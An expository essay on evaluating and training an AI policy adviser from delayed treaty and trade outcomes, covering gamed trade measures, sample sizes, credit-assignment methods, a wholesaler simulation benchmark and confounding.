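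Inflated trade between mainland China and Hong Kong became a public issue in 2013. Mainland firms were overstating their exports to Hong Kong to bring money past China's capital controls, and some were moving the same goods over the border and back. Chinese customs recorded a 93% rise in exports to Hong Kong in March 2013 from a year earlier, while Hong Kong recorded a much smaller rise in imports from the mainland. Regulators began a crackdown in May, and growth in China's total recorded exports fell from about 15% in April to 1% that month. In September 2014 China's currency regulator, the State Administration of Foreign Exchange, said it had found almost $10 billion of fraudulent trade since April 2013.

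Those firms were deceiving their own government, which had strong reasons to catch them. A government that wanted its trade with a particular country to look healthy could let such firms continue and would not have to forge anything itself.

The ministry can protect itself from false figures in the partner's statistics by scoring trade from its own country's records. But comparing the two countries' records cannot expose a false invoice that customs officers on both sides accept, or the same goods actually crossing the border ten times. Import duties usually discourage such invoices, because a buyer who declares a higher price pays more duty. A free-trade agreement removes the duty and therefore the deterrent, so trade under the agreements that an adviser recommends may be unusually easy to inflate. The ministry would need to look for prices far above the market level and for goods that leave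 the country soon after they arrive.

### What China promised and what it bought

Governments also promise trade that never takes place. Under the "Phase One" agreement, which took effect in February 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. A week after the signing, President Trump said the figure could be closer to $300 billion.

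| Purchases over 2020 and 2021 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| At 2017 levels | 302.4 |
| Promised | 502.4 |
| Actual | 288.8 |

China bought 57% of the US exports it had promised to buy, according to The Jakarta Post's *China didn't buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022). WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* reports that China's purchases were $13.6 billion below even the 2017 level. China bought 39% of the promised vehicles and parts, and 18% of the promised aircraft, engines and parts, according to GTR's *New data reveals failure of US-China phase one trade pact*.

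An adviser scored on the signing would have earned full marks for this agreement, while one scored on trade after two years would have earned nothing. A shortfall this large would also have been very hard to hide. The economist Chad Bown tracked China's purchases of goods each month using both Chinese customs data and American export data, as he explained in *Here's How Much China Has Bought From the U.S* (2020). The episode is good evidence for counting trade instead of signatures, but only weak evidence for waiting eight years to do it, because the monthly figures showed China falling behind from the start.

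The deal's failure is not clear evidence of bad faith. Bown called the commitments "completely unrealistic" in Semafor's *Failed 2019 US-Beijing trade deal holds lessons for summit*. Gregory Daco, then chief US economist at Oxford Economics, had warned at the signing that the target would mean more than doubling American exports to China, which he thought would be difficult unless China diverted purchases from other countries. The distinction between an insincere promise and an impossible one may not matter much for scoring an adviser, because an adviser that recommended an impossible target would deserve a low score even if the partner had meant to meet it.

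### Real purchases that suit the measure

A partner can also do well on a trade measure without falsifying any records. According to the White House, China has committed to buying 25 million tons of American soybeans a year through 2028, but its purchases in 2026 were uneven. In June, its imports of American soybeans were 20.6% lower than a year earlier, while its imports from Brazil were 13.7% higher (Patrick, 2026, *Brazil widens lead over US in China's soybean market despite Trump-Xi deal*). China then bought about a million tons of American soybeans in one week in early September, before President Xi was due in Washington on 24 September (Cao and Thukral, 2026, *China buys 1 million tons of US soybeans ahead of Xi visit*).

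Those purchases brought the total to nearly half of the annual commitment, according to China Economic Review's *China buys 1MN tons of soy ahead of US summit* (2026). By mid-November China was close to the full amount. The timing fits a government that buys to please its partner before a meeting or a deadline, but it could also have commercial causes. China Economic Review mentions that Brazil's stocks were running down, and American farmers harvest soybeans in the autumn.

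The ministry would count 2026 as a success if it measured orders in the calendar year, but not if it measured shipments in the fiscal year that ended in September. Good (2026), in *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying*, reports that American soybean exports to China fell by 33%, to 14.5 million tons, in that fiscal year. Shipments are the safer measure because a buyer can cancel an order before the goods leave port.

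The choice of product also matters, because an adviser scored only on soybeans would learn that its terms had worked. Soybean orders recovered, but China's purchases of other American farm goods were heading for a seven-year low, with no reported sales of wheat or corn in the current marketing year. China had separately promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year. Good (2026) reports in *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* that China was unlikely to meet that promise in 2026. China said that further purchases depended on tariff cuts that the two countries had agreed on but not yet carried out.

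Switching suppliers in this way costs the buyer far less than the value of the trade. If soybeans sell for $400 a ton and American ones cost $20 more than Brazilian ones, buying 25 million tons from the United States creates $10 billion of trade at an extra cost of only $500 million. The extra cost, not the total value of the trade, has to deter an insincere partner.

### Cooperating until the scoring day

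In the example of ten agreements a year, the ministry checks trade only in the eighth year. A partner that knew this could neglect the agreement for seven years and then buy heavily in the eighth. If cooperation costs it 2 a year, the pretence costs 2 instead of 16. The ministry can prevent this by requiring the preset level of trade in every year, or by scoring the total over all eight. With a total, a single bad harvest matters less, but a partner can stop buying once it has bought enough.

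Under any of these rules, the partner can stop cooperating the day after the adviser is scored. States do sometimes wait for a known date. Leeds and Savun explain that some alliances reach their scheduled end because a member has lost interest but prefers to let the treaty expire, as its terms allow, instead of breaking it. An adviser scored on the last day of such an alliance would still learn that the partner was committed to it, even though the partner had lost interest.

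One remedy is to keep the scoring date secret. In the case for waiting, each year of pretence costs the partner 2 and a successful score earns it 20. The same figures are used here, without discounting. If the date is announced for the eighth year, the partner spends 16 and makes a net gain of 4. If the ministry instead secretly draws the date by lot from years four to 12, the average is still eight, but a partner that wants to be certain of its score must pretend for 12 years, at a cost of 24. If it stops after eight, there is a five-in-nine chance that the scoring day has passed, so it spends 16 for an expected return of about 11. Stopping after any other year also loses money on average.

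This works only if the partner cannot tell when the scoring day has passed. If the adviser's terms become more generous in the sixth year, the partner can guess why and stop pretending. A partner that pretends until it sees such a change spends 16 on average and again comes out 4 ahead. The ministry could withhold every score until the twelfth year, but it would wait four years longer than under the original rule.

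Random dates also make scores harder to compare. If 5% of surviving agreements fail each year, 81% will last four years and only 54% will last 12. Training should therefore reinforce the adviser's recommendation less strongly for a success after four years than for one after 12. With the right baseline for four years, 0.81, the strength is 0.19. If the ministry instead used the average baseline for all dates, about 0.67, the strength would be 0.33, and the adviser would be learning partly from which date happened to be drawn.

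The date of the evaluation would also be hard to keep secret for 12 years, because every partner would want to know it and the officials who knew it would change jobs or leave. Drawing lots each year would help, because nobody can leak a date that the ministry hasn't drawn yet. A parliament might still object if the government would not say when it planned to judge its own advice, and a sincere partner would find it harder to plan.

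The ministry could instead announce several dates. Suppose it scores each agreement in years four, eight and 12, requires cooperation throughout the years before each date, and weights the three scores equally. A partner that pretends for four years spends 8 to gain 6.7, one that pretends for eight years spends 16 to gain 13.3, and one that pretends for all 12 spends 24 to gain 20. Faking loses money in every case, so the ministry doesn't need to keep the dates secret.

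Repeated scoring has drawbacks. The ministry must collect data for 12 years, and the full result arrives four years later than before. If an agreement passes in the eighth year and collapses in the ninth, training will already have taught the adviser to favour its terms. A failing score in the twelfth year would work against that training, but by then the ministry may be training a different model. The partner can also leave freely after the last date, unless the ministry keeps scoring the agreement for as long as it runs. Even so, several public dates seem better than one secret date, because they still deter pretence when everyone knows the rule.

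The table shows what a partner would have to do to fake each measure, and how the ministry could make that harder.

| Measure | What faking it would take | How to make faking harder |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty is still in force | Not cancelling it, and reaffirming it when asked | Measure something else as well |
| The ally joins a war | Sending just enough troops to meet the definition | Compare the contribution with what the treaty requires |
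| Peacetime military contributions | Paying for bases, exercises or stocks every year, with no intention of fighting | Favour contributions that the ministry's country would keep |
| Trade in the partner's records | Altering the figures, or ignoring firms that do | Use the ministry's own customs records |
| Trade in both countries' records | Finding traders on both sides to use false invoices, or sending goods in circles | Check prices, and look for goods that leave again |
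| Orders for one product | Switching from another supplier, or cancelling orders later | Count shipments of all products |
| Trade in the eighth year only | One year of heavy buying | Require the level in every year |
| Trade in every year up to a known date | Eight years of real trade, and then stopping | Score again at later dates |
| Trade up to each of several dates | Real trade for as long as the scoring continues | Keep scoring while the agreement is in force |

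## How much can be learned from few and late results

Even if no partner faked anything, the ministry would still have only ten scores a year to learn from. So few scores limit how well it can compare two advisers, and limit even more what an adviser can learn from training.

### How many agreements a comparison takes

Suppose the ministry wants to know whether a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing terms, succeeds more often than its old one. It assigns each policy at random to half of its agreements and compares the success rates. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂ and each policy covers n agreements, the observed difference has a standard error of

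√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

Researchers usually ask for 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that two equally good policies would produce a "significant" difference only 5% of the time, and the second that a real difference has an 80% chance of producing one. Together they require the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), so

n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

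For success rates of 60% and 70%, n is 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 353 agreements for each policy. At ten agreements a year, the ministry would need 71 years to make all 706 and another eight to see the last result.

| True success rates | Agreements for each policy | Years of decisions | Years until the last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | 1,467 | 293 | 301 |
| 60% and 70% | 353 | 71 | 79 |
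| 60% and 80% | 79 | 16 | 24 |
| 60% and 90% | 29 | 6 | 14 |

Halving the difference between two advisers roughly quadruples the number of agreements needed to detect it. A ministry could therefore detect a very bad adviser within a few decades, but detecting one that is only slightly worse than another would take longer than anyone's career.

If the ministry knew that its old policy succeeds exactly 60% of the time, it could use the new policy for every agreement and would need only 181 agreements to tell 60% from 70%. That would take 18 years, plus eight more for the last results to arrive. But the old rate would come from an earlier period, when agreements may have been easier or harder to keep.

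Although these standards suit a ministry that wants proof, a ministry that has to choose a policy anyway can settle for weaker evidence. After ten years of decisions, with 50 agreements under each policy, the chance of a statistically significant difference is only about 18% if the true success rates are 60% and 70%. But if the ministry picks the policy with more successes, it will be right about 85% of the time. That is useful for choosing between two advisers, even if the results arrive in the eighteenth year and half of the partners have received the worse terms in the meantime.

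Training needs more than this, because it has to find out which parts of the advice to change.

### One score for many pieces of advice

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt at a task. Here it is the life of one agreement, from the first recommendation to the final score. The simplest way to judge a recommendation, called Monte Carlo estimation, is to average the final scores of all the episodes that included it. The estimate is right on average, but everything else that affected those episodes adds noise.

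Suppose the ministry scores the adviser on total trade, and a clause that the adviser recommends at signing raises the total by $50 million. Unrelated events move trade up or down each year with a standard deviation of $100 million. To measure the effect after one year, the ministry would need about 63 agreements with the clause and 63 without it. After eight years, it would need about 502 of each, because the yearly variances add up. A score of 1 or 0 can't become noisier in this way, because its standard deviation never exceeds 0.5. But it may become less informative if later events outweigh the effect of the early advice.

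A longer delay also increases the number of possible histories that an average has to cover. If each year can go one of two ways, an eight-year agreement has 256 possible histories, and the ministry would need at least 26 years to see each one once. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of estimates that a delayed reward makes noisier can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the delay.

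Temporal-difference learning avoids some of this noise by not comparing early advice with the final score directly. It keeps an estimate of the chance of success at each stage and moves each estimate towards the next one:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next stage's estimate − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, and at the last stage the actual score replaces the next estimate. An adviser's first-year estimate can then improve as soon as the second-year estimate does. But the second-year estimate may itself be wrong, and a final result affects earlier estimates only slowly.

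For example, suppose each agreement has eight yearly stages, every estimate starts at zero, α is 0.1, and every agreement succeeds. The first success raises the eighth-year estimate to 0.1. The second raises the seventh-year estimate to 0.01, and the third raises the sixth-year estimate to 0.001. The first-year estimate stays at zero until the eighth success, which raises it to only 0.00000001. It takes 77 successes for the first-year estimate to pass 0.5, compared with seven using Monte Carlo estimation at the same learning rate.

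Starting from a sensible estimate, such as 0.6, makes the early errors smaller, but the result still takes just as long to affect the estimates for earlier stages. A common remedy is to pass part of each correction back to earlier stages immediately, multiplying it by, say, 0.9 for each step back. The first of eight yearly stages then receives 48% of the correction made at the last. But if the adviser makes a recommendation every month over the same eight years, the first of the 96 stages receives only about 0.005%. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of decisions between the advice and the result, as well as the number of years.

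### Sharing out a late reward

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed RUDDER, an algorithm that moves the reward to the steps that seem to have produced it. It trains a neural network on finished episodes to predict the final score at every step, then gives each step the change in that prediction as its reward.

Suppose the network predicts a 60% chance that an agreement will succeed, based on the adviser's opening terms. In the third year the adviser recommends retaliating over a missed tariff cut, and the prediction falls to 45%. In the fifth year the adviser recommends a compromise, and the prediction rises to 75%. The agreement eventually succeeds. The three recommendations receive rewards of 0.60, −0.15 and 0.30, and the remaining 0.25 becomes a correction at the end. An ordinary late score would have rewarded the retaliation as much as the compromise.

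The rewards still add up to 1, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that sharing them out this way doesn't change which policy is best. If the predictions are perfect, the expected future reward after each step is zero, so delay is no longer a problem. Imperfect predictions can still slow learning by rewarding steps that did nothing.

In one test of RUDDER, a program moved around a grid and only its first two moves mattered. The right pair lost 50 points at once and earned 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50 at once. With a delay of six moves, a temporal-difference method needed about 14,700 episodes to learn the right pair, and RUDDER needed about 1,000. With a delay of 20 moves, they needed about 187,000 and 1,100 respectively.

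Results on 52 Atari video games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm gave higher final scores in 29 games and lower or equal scores in the rest. It helped most in games where points came late. In Bowling, which awards points only at the end of a turn, the average score rose from 56 to 192. In Hero, the average fell from about 32,400 to 15,100 because the network had attached rewards to irrelevant events.

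These figures date from 2018, but the limit they show still applies to the ministry. RUDDER made delay almost harmless in the grid test, but it needed about a thousand finished episodes. At ten agreements a year, the ministry would need a century to complete that many. A network trained on only a few dozen agreements would probably assign much of the credit by chance.

### Credit assignment for language models

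Much recent work concerns language models that complete a task over many turns, for instance by searching the web or running code. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers, published between January 2024 and July 2026, on credit assignment for such models and for single long answers. A household task in the text-based simulator ALFWorld, or a purchase on the simulated shopping site WebShop, takes five to 20 turns, while repairing real software can take more than 100. By Zhang's rough calculation, a task of 100 turns makes the training signal a hundred times weaker relative to the noise, but Zhang warns that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general.

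Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, reviewed 1,547 papers on long tasks. They found that in both training and evaluation, a single final score becomes less informative as a task needs more steps, and researchers respond by scoring the steps. Chen and colleagues warn that if the step scores used in training and those used in testing rest on the same assumptions about progress, the test will miss any error in those assumptions.

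One method of this kind uses hindsight. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call it HCAPO. It works as follows:

1. A model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a final score.
2. For each action, the same model reads the situation at that point together with the successful outcome, and the algorithm measures how probable the action now looks.
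3. The algorithm divides this probability by the average for the attempt. An action with a ratio above 1 looks more useful than the others and earns extra credit.
4. Training combines this credit with the ordinary final score.

The calculation takes only about 8% of training time because the model only evaluates actions it has already taken. When every action received the same credit, a model with seven billion parameters had a success rate of 77.6% on ALFWorld and 66.1% on WebShop. HCAPO raised these rates to 91.4% and 73.8%. Another method, which compares actions taken in matching situations, did almost as well, with 90.8% and 72.8%. By the end of training, WebShop attempts took about six steps with HCAPO, compared with about eight with uniform credit.

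An eight-step task on a shopping site is very different from diplomacy that lasts eight years, partly because a developer can repeat the shopping task thousands of times. Judgements made in hindsight may also be less reliable for a treaty. A model told that an alliance survived may rate every concession along the way as sensible, much as the students in Baron and Hershey's experiment preferred decisions that had turned out well. Zhang points out that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from an action's contribution.

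### Ninety days of buying vegetables

The most direct test of whether current models learn from delayed effects is SMB Bench, a business simulation described in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026). A model runs the buying desk of a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 simulated days. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Each morning the model starts a fresh conversation and can learn about earlier days only from the business records and its own notebook. It checks suppliers' offers, places orders, and decides which customers to protect with emergency purchases if stock runs short.

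The effects of its decisions appear late or not at all. Shoppers who find an empty shelf leave no record of what they wanted. Regular customers who receive short deliveries order less in later weeks, and three weeks of deliveries 10% short can reduce their orders by two thirds. Emergency purchases keep them happy but cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price, which leaves less cash for ordinary stock.

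Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models on six businesses, each under three conditions: a normal quarter, one in which customers react to short deliveries, and one in which the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. On the first day, the buyer sees the same information in all three. They gave each model three attempts at each of the 18 tasks and scored 859 quarters by the change in the business's value. They also ran three simple programs for comparison, one of which always orders enough to cover expected sales plus a small buffer.

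| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program written from expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest of the 16 models | −$8,667 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule on average, and none did so reliably in every run.

The models' notes help explain why. Bansal and colleagues studied nine of the models in detail and found 136 cases in which a model wrote down a numerical forecast of demand. In 107 of those cases, the model then stocked less than 60% of its forecast. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, kept ordering too little, and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

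The same gap appeared with the regular customers. Short deliveries drove orders down in 323 quarters, and models connected the two in writing in 69 of them (21%). They both noted the connection and protected all six customers within three days in only 12 of the 323 (4%). Grok 4.7 wrote down the connection in 26 quarters but never acted in time. In one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the drop to outside demand on day 33 and did not start protecting customers until day 71.

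Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that notes are an incomplete record of why a model acts, so some models may have understood more than they wrote. But the models' behaviour also suggests that they weren't learning from lost orders. A model that was learning from them should extend protection more in quarters when customers react than in normal ones, and from day 14 onwards none of the nine models reliably did. Two of them had already protected most or all customers by then, so they had little room to extend protection further.

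The clearest success came from an accidental experiment. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon protected two of six customers on day 2. By day 10 the other four had visibly cut their orders by 40–50% while the protected two had not, and the model protected the remaining four that morning. A ministry's adviser might learn in a similar way if its government gave comparable partners different terms, though the difference in results would take years to appear.

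SMB Bench covers one kind of business, and its designers chose delayed effects that were large enough to matter. Even so, its findings suggest that if a ministry puts late results in an adviser's files and lets the adviser draw its own conclusions, the adviser may describe a mistake correctly and then repeat it.

### Replaying the same morning

In the simulator, unlike in diplomacy, researchers can also restore any morning exactly, change one decision, and run the rest of the quarter with the same random events. Any difference in profit is the effect of that decision. Bansal and colleagues did this for 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had written that it should order more. The models had raised their orders in only eight of these cases. When the researchers placed the missing orders, the quarter's net value rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

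Zhang shows that if both runs start from the same restored situation and follow the same rules after the action, the average difference between their results is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. This makes the comparison stronger than one based on written records, which may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or harmed.

To adapt Zhang's proof to diplomacy, suppose half of all partners are secretly fragile, an adviser gives aid only to those partners, and every agreement succeeds. If the fragile partners would have failed without aid and the others would have succeeded either way, giving aid to everyone would raise success by 50 percentage points compared with giving it to no one. If the fragile partners never needed aid and it would have ruined the other agreements, giving it to everyone would lower success by 50 points. The records would be identical in both cases,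 because they include neither the partners' fragility nor what would have happened otherwise.

Replay also reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose new terms turn 10% of agreements from failures into successes and never do the reverse, raising the success rate from 60% to 70%. In replayed pairs, which no ministry can collect, most agreements end the same way under both sets of terms, and only the pairs that end differently are informative. Six differences in the same direction are enough for significance at 5%. About 78 pairs give an 80% chance of finding six, compared with 706 separate agreements without replay. This is the best case, since testing terms that helped some agreements and harmed others would take more pairs.

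Bansal and colleagues also used replay for training. They restored 16 mornings between days 60 and 85 of old runs and had Qwen3.8, a 27-billion-parameter open model, finish the quarter four times from each one. An attempt scored 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. When all four attempts got the same score, the model learned nothing from them. This happened for half of the mornings.

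They then tested the model on 12 quarters at a business it had never seen. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one, and the model dropped its protection of customers about once a quarter instead of about six times. It recognised the effects of empty shelves about as often as before, so training seems to have improved its consistency more than its understanding. The average loss shrank from $5,984 to $4,495, but the difference of $1,489 had a standard error of $1,133 and could easily be due to chance. Even with perfect replay and a lag of at most 30 days, 12 quarters were too few to show whether training had raised profits.

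### Borrowing results from elsewhere

A ministry can't replay its own agreements, so it has to find more results elsewhere, such as from other governments. If 20 ministries each made ten agreements a year, used the same two policies and shared their results, they would make the 706 agreements needed to tell 60% from 70% in about three and a half years, instead of the 71 years one ministry would need. They would still have to wait eight years after the last agreement for its result.

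Pooled results are only useful to the extent that countries are alike. Terms that work for a large importer may fail for a small one. A common compromise moves each country's own record towards the average of the pool, as if it had some extra agreements with the average success rate. Suppose a ministry has had eight successes in ten, the pool's rate is 60%, and the ministry gives the pool the weight of 20 agreements. Its estimate is

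(8 + 0.6 × 20) ÷ (10 + 20) = 67%

This figure is probably closer to the truth than 80%. The weight should be smaller if countries differ greatly, but estimating how much they differ also takes data. Pooling is also politically difficult because members would have to reveal what their advisers recommended, and some members negotiate with one another.

Historical cases already have known results, but there may be fewer of them than a ministry would like. Leeds and Savun's data on bilateral alliances contain only 304 from 1816 to 1989. A more awkward problem is leakage, in which a model is trained or tested on cases whose results are already in its training data. As of December 2026, only agreements signed in 2018 or earlier have eight-year results, and a current model's training data probably include those results.

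Suppose the ministry tests a model by asking which old agreements lasted. The model would get 60% right using only the evidence available at signing, but it has memorized the outcomes of half the agreements. It will score about 80%, getting all of the memorized half right and 60% of the rest. A larger test would only make the ministry more confident in the wrong figure. Training on such cases has the same problem, because it rewards memorization.

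The ministry could remove names and dates, but a model may still recognise a treaty from the details it needs to give good advice. It could use a model trained only on text from before each agreement, but that model would probably be much less capable. Or it could use only agreements signed after the model's training data ended, but then it would face the eight-year wait again. Turtel and colleagues were able to train on 5,120 questions about past events because those questions took weeks at most to resolve.

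Imitating successful negotiators may be a poor substitute for learning from scored results. In an early experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained a different open model to imitate 65,235 recorded actions from 44 profitable quarters. It became better at predicting the recorded actions, but when it had to finish 24 quarters itself, it broke down in 17 and never beat the original run. They suspect this was partly because the records left out the private reasoning behind each action. Diplomatic archives include more of this reasoning but still omit much of it.

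A simulator can generate any number of episodes and replay them, but running more of them makes the answer more precise without making the simulator more accurate. SMB Bench could fit shoppers' demand to public sales data and check its rules with working wholesalers, but nobody has comparable data on how governments decide whether to keep their promises.

Lessons from a simulation may also fail to carry over, even to a very similar setting. At one simulated business, the trained buyer cut its unreliable supplier's share of orders by 17 percentage points after the trouble began. At the next, where the dependable alternatives took two days to deliver instead of one, the unreliable supplier's share rose from 67% to 75%, although the buyer's notebook recorded the cancelled orders. A real alliance differs from a simulated one by much more than a day's delivery time. A ministry could reasonably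 use simulation to discard policies that fail even there. But if a simulation predicted that new terms would raise the success rate from 60% to 80%, testing that prediction would still take about 158 real agreements.

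## Separating the effect of advice from events in the interval

An adviser scored eight years after giving advice gets credit or blame for everything else that affected the result. In that time, ministers may follow only half of the advice, and a partner country may fight a war, elect a new government or enter a recession. China's purchases under the Phase One agreement, for example, were due in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting trade almost everywhere.

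### Noise averages out and confounding does not

Some events are just as likely whatever the adviser recommends. A flood that closes a partner's main port may make an agreement fail, but the quality of the terms doesn't affect the chance of a flood. Such events add noise to the success rate, and more data reduces that noise. If 60% of agreements succeed, the success rate among 25 unrelated agreements will typically differ from 60% by about ten percentage points, and the rate among 100 by about five.

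More data doesn't remove the bias from a confounder that is correlated with the advice. Suppose agreements with booming partners succeed 80% of the time and those with slumping partners 40% of the time, whatever the terms. The adviser recommends a review clause, which lets either side reopen the terms, to 20 of 100 booming partners and 80 of 100 slumping ones. Agreements with the clause succeed 48% of the time and those without it 72%. The clause has no effect, yet training on these results would teach the adviser to drop it. A thousand more agreements would only make the ministry more certain that the clause lowers the success rate by 24 points.

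The ministry can remove this error by comparing booming partners only with each other, and doing the same for slumping ones, if it recorded which were which. But it may not have recorded everything that matters. For instance, ministers who follow advice only when they already agree with it may be following it mainly in easy cases, and the files will seldom show how easy a case looked at the time.

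### What predicts a broken alliance

Research on alliances provides evidence about which outside events matter. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) examined why states broke about a quarter of the commitments that wars brought into effect between 1816 and 1944. She looked at how much a state stood to lose by breaking its word and what had changed since it signed.

Major powers and non-democracies, which she argues suffer less from breaking a promise, were more likely to break their promises. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy, such as a new kind of regime, also strongly predicted broken promises. An adviser can consider a partner's power and regime at signing, but can rarely foresee a revolution six years later.

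Invented figures that fit her average show how much this could affect a score. If half of all allies go through such a change, and allies break their promises 40% of the time with a change and 10% without one, the overall rate of broken promises is 25%. An adviser whose allies all happened to stay stable would then have a record of 90%, while an equally good adviser whose allies all changed would have 60%.

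Rivals can see these changes too, as Long points out in *A Winning Proposition?*, so a change of regime could make both a war more likely and the ally less likely to fight in it.

Historical data don't provide a ready-made correction, though. Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984*, used 207 alliances to estimate how the risk of an alliance ending varied with conditions over time. Security and domestic politics had broadly the effects that theory predicted. But of two predictions from the theory that states ally to pool their strength, one received some support and the other was in the wrong direction. Alliances also seemed more likely to dissolve the longer they had lasted, so even the normal rate of failure depends on an alliance's age.

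### Shocks that hit many agreements at once

The sample sizes calculated earlier, such as the 353 agreements per policy needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, are based on the assumption that agreements succeed or fail independently. A global recession can break that assumption by damaging all ten of a year's agreements at once.

The within-year correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from the year. If it is 0.2 and 60% of agreements succeed on average, the chance of success typically swings between about 38% in a bad year and 82% in a good one. Medical researchers have the same problem when they treat several patients at each hospital. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derived a formula for how much it changes the sample needed. If one adviser handles all the agreements in some years and its rival handles all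 those in others, the multiplier is

1 + (agreements a year − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The ministry would then need 988 agreements for each adviser instead of 353, or 2.8 times as many. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* gives the same factor for a trial in which surgeons insert about ten electrodes in each patient.

If each adviser instead handles five agreements every year, a recession lowers both success rates by about the same amount, so its effect mostly cancels out when the ministry subtracts one rate from the other. The multiplier falls to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the ministry needs fewer agreements than it would with no shared shocks. The table applies the general formula to uneven splits, assuming that the two advisers take turns having the larger share.

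| Division of each year's ten agreements | Multiplier | Agreements for each adviser | Years of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten and none | 2.8 | 988 | 198 |
| Eight and two | 1.52 | 537 | 107 |
| Seven and three | 1.12 | 395 | 79 |
| Five and five | 0.8 | 282 | 56 |

A correlation of 0.2 may be too high. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, although the range is wide, and at 0.05 the multiplier for whole years is only 1.45. But trade agreements, unlike school classes, overlap in time, which makes the problem worse. Agreements signed in 2026 and 2027 share seven of their eight years, so a war in 2033 would affect about 80 agreements from eight different years of advice. A ministry that replaces its adviser in 2026 is comparing two periods, and it can't fix that by collecting more agreements from each.

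The advisers or terms being compared should therefore run over the same period and be assigned to agreements at random. This doesn't fully cancel the effect of events, because an event may affect one set of terms more than another. If terms A beat terms B by 20 points in calm years and lose to them by 20 in recessions, a comparison of five agreements of each in a calm year will favour A, even with random assignment. The ministry also needs results from several recessions.

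Research on training language-model agents has met this limit. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calls the part of the variation in scores that outside events explain the "luck share". Giving two attempts the same events reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by that share. The remaining variance isn't due to skill alone, because whether an agent survives a fault can depend on what it does. In a simple example in *Look Back* (2026), comparing eight attempts under the same events gives a less noisy training signal than comparing eight under separate events only if luck matters at least 2.5 times as much as the interaction between events and actions.

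Running agreements side by side also doesn't help the ministry judge an adviser against a fixed minimum standard, because there is no other result to subtract. If the outcomes of agreements from the same year have a correlation of 0.2, ten of them are about as informative about the adviser's average success rate as 3.6 unrelated ones.

### Why governments rarely draw lots

Governments seldom choose treaty terms at random. The partner has to agree to the terms, and would probably demand the better version if it learned it had lost a draw. Nobody wants to experiment with a promise to fight a war, and ministers would find it hard to defend randomly chosen terms in parliament.

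A ministry could use the lottery only when the adviser rates two sets of terms almost equally. If the adviser gives one a 62% chance of success and the other 60%, choosing by lot lowers the expected chance of success by an average of one percentage point, compared with always choosing the higher-rated terms. The ministry could also choose at random which adviser drafts the advice for each case, instead of which terms to offer. The partner would never need to know, and ministers would still see a serious proposal every time. This would show which adviser does better, but not which clauses affected the result.

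The comparison can still be valid when ministers follow only some of the advice, provided that the ministry groups agreements by what the adviser recommended rather than what ministers did. Suppose new terms raise the success rate by ten percentage points, but ministers adopt them in only half the cases where the adviser recommends them. The two groups will then differ by five points. Dividing this difference by one half, the share of cases in which ministers adopted the terms, gives the full ten-point effect if the recommendation affects success only through adoption. The ministry would need a sample roughly four times as large as if ministers always followed the advice.

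### Comparison countries and synthetic control

Without random assignment, the ministry has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The simplest way is to look at how similar countries fared. If trade with a partner grew by 50% and trade between comparable countries without an agreement grew by 30%, the agreement might account for 20 percentage points of the growth.

The estimated effect of a policy can depend on the countries chosen for comparison. Britain's departure from the European Union is a useful test because it was a large change in trade policy with nearly ten years of results. Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025) notes that comparing Britain with France and Germany, or with the G7 average, shows no effect on British GDP. But those economies also grew weakly after 2016, for different reasons.

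Synthetic control chooses the comparison by calculation instead of judgement. It builds an artificial partner from a weighted average of others, in four steps:

1. Collect cases that had no agreement, with their results from before and after the signing date.
2. Find weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that make the average of these cases match the real partner before signing.
3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same average for the years after signing.
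4. Subtract it from what the partner actually did.

For example, the best match might be 50% of country Q, 30% of R and 20% of S. If their trade indices rise from 100 at signing to 140, 120 and 110, the artificial partner reaches 0.5 × 140 + 0.3 × 120 + 0.2 × 110 = 128. If the real partner reached 150, the estimated effect would be 22 points.

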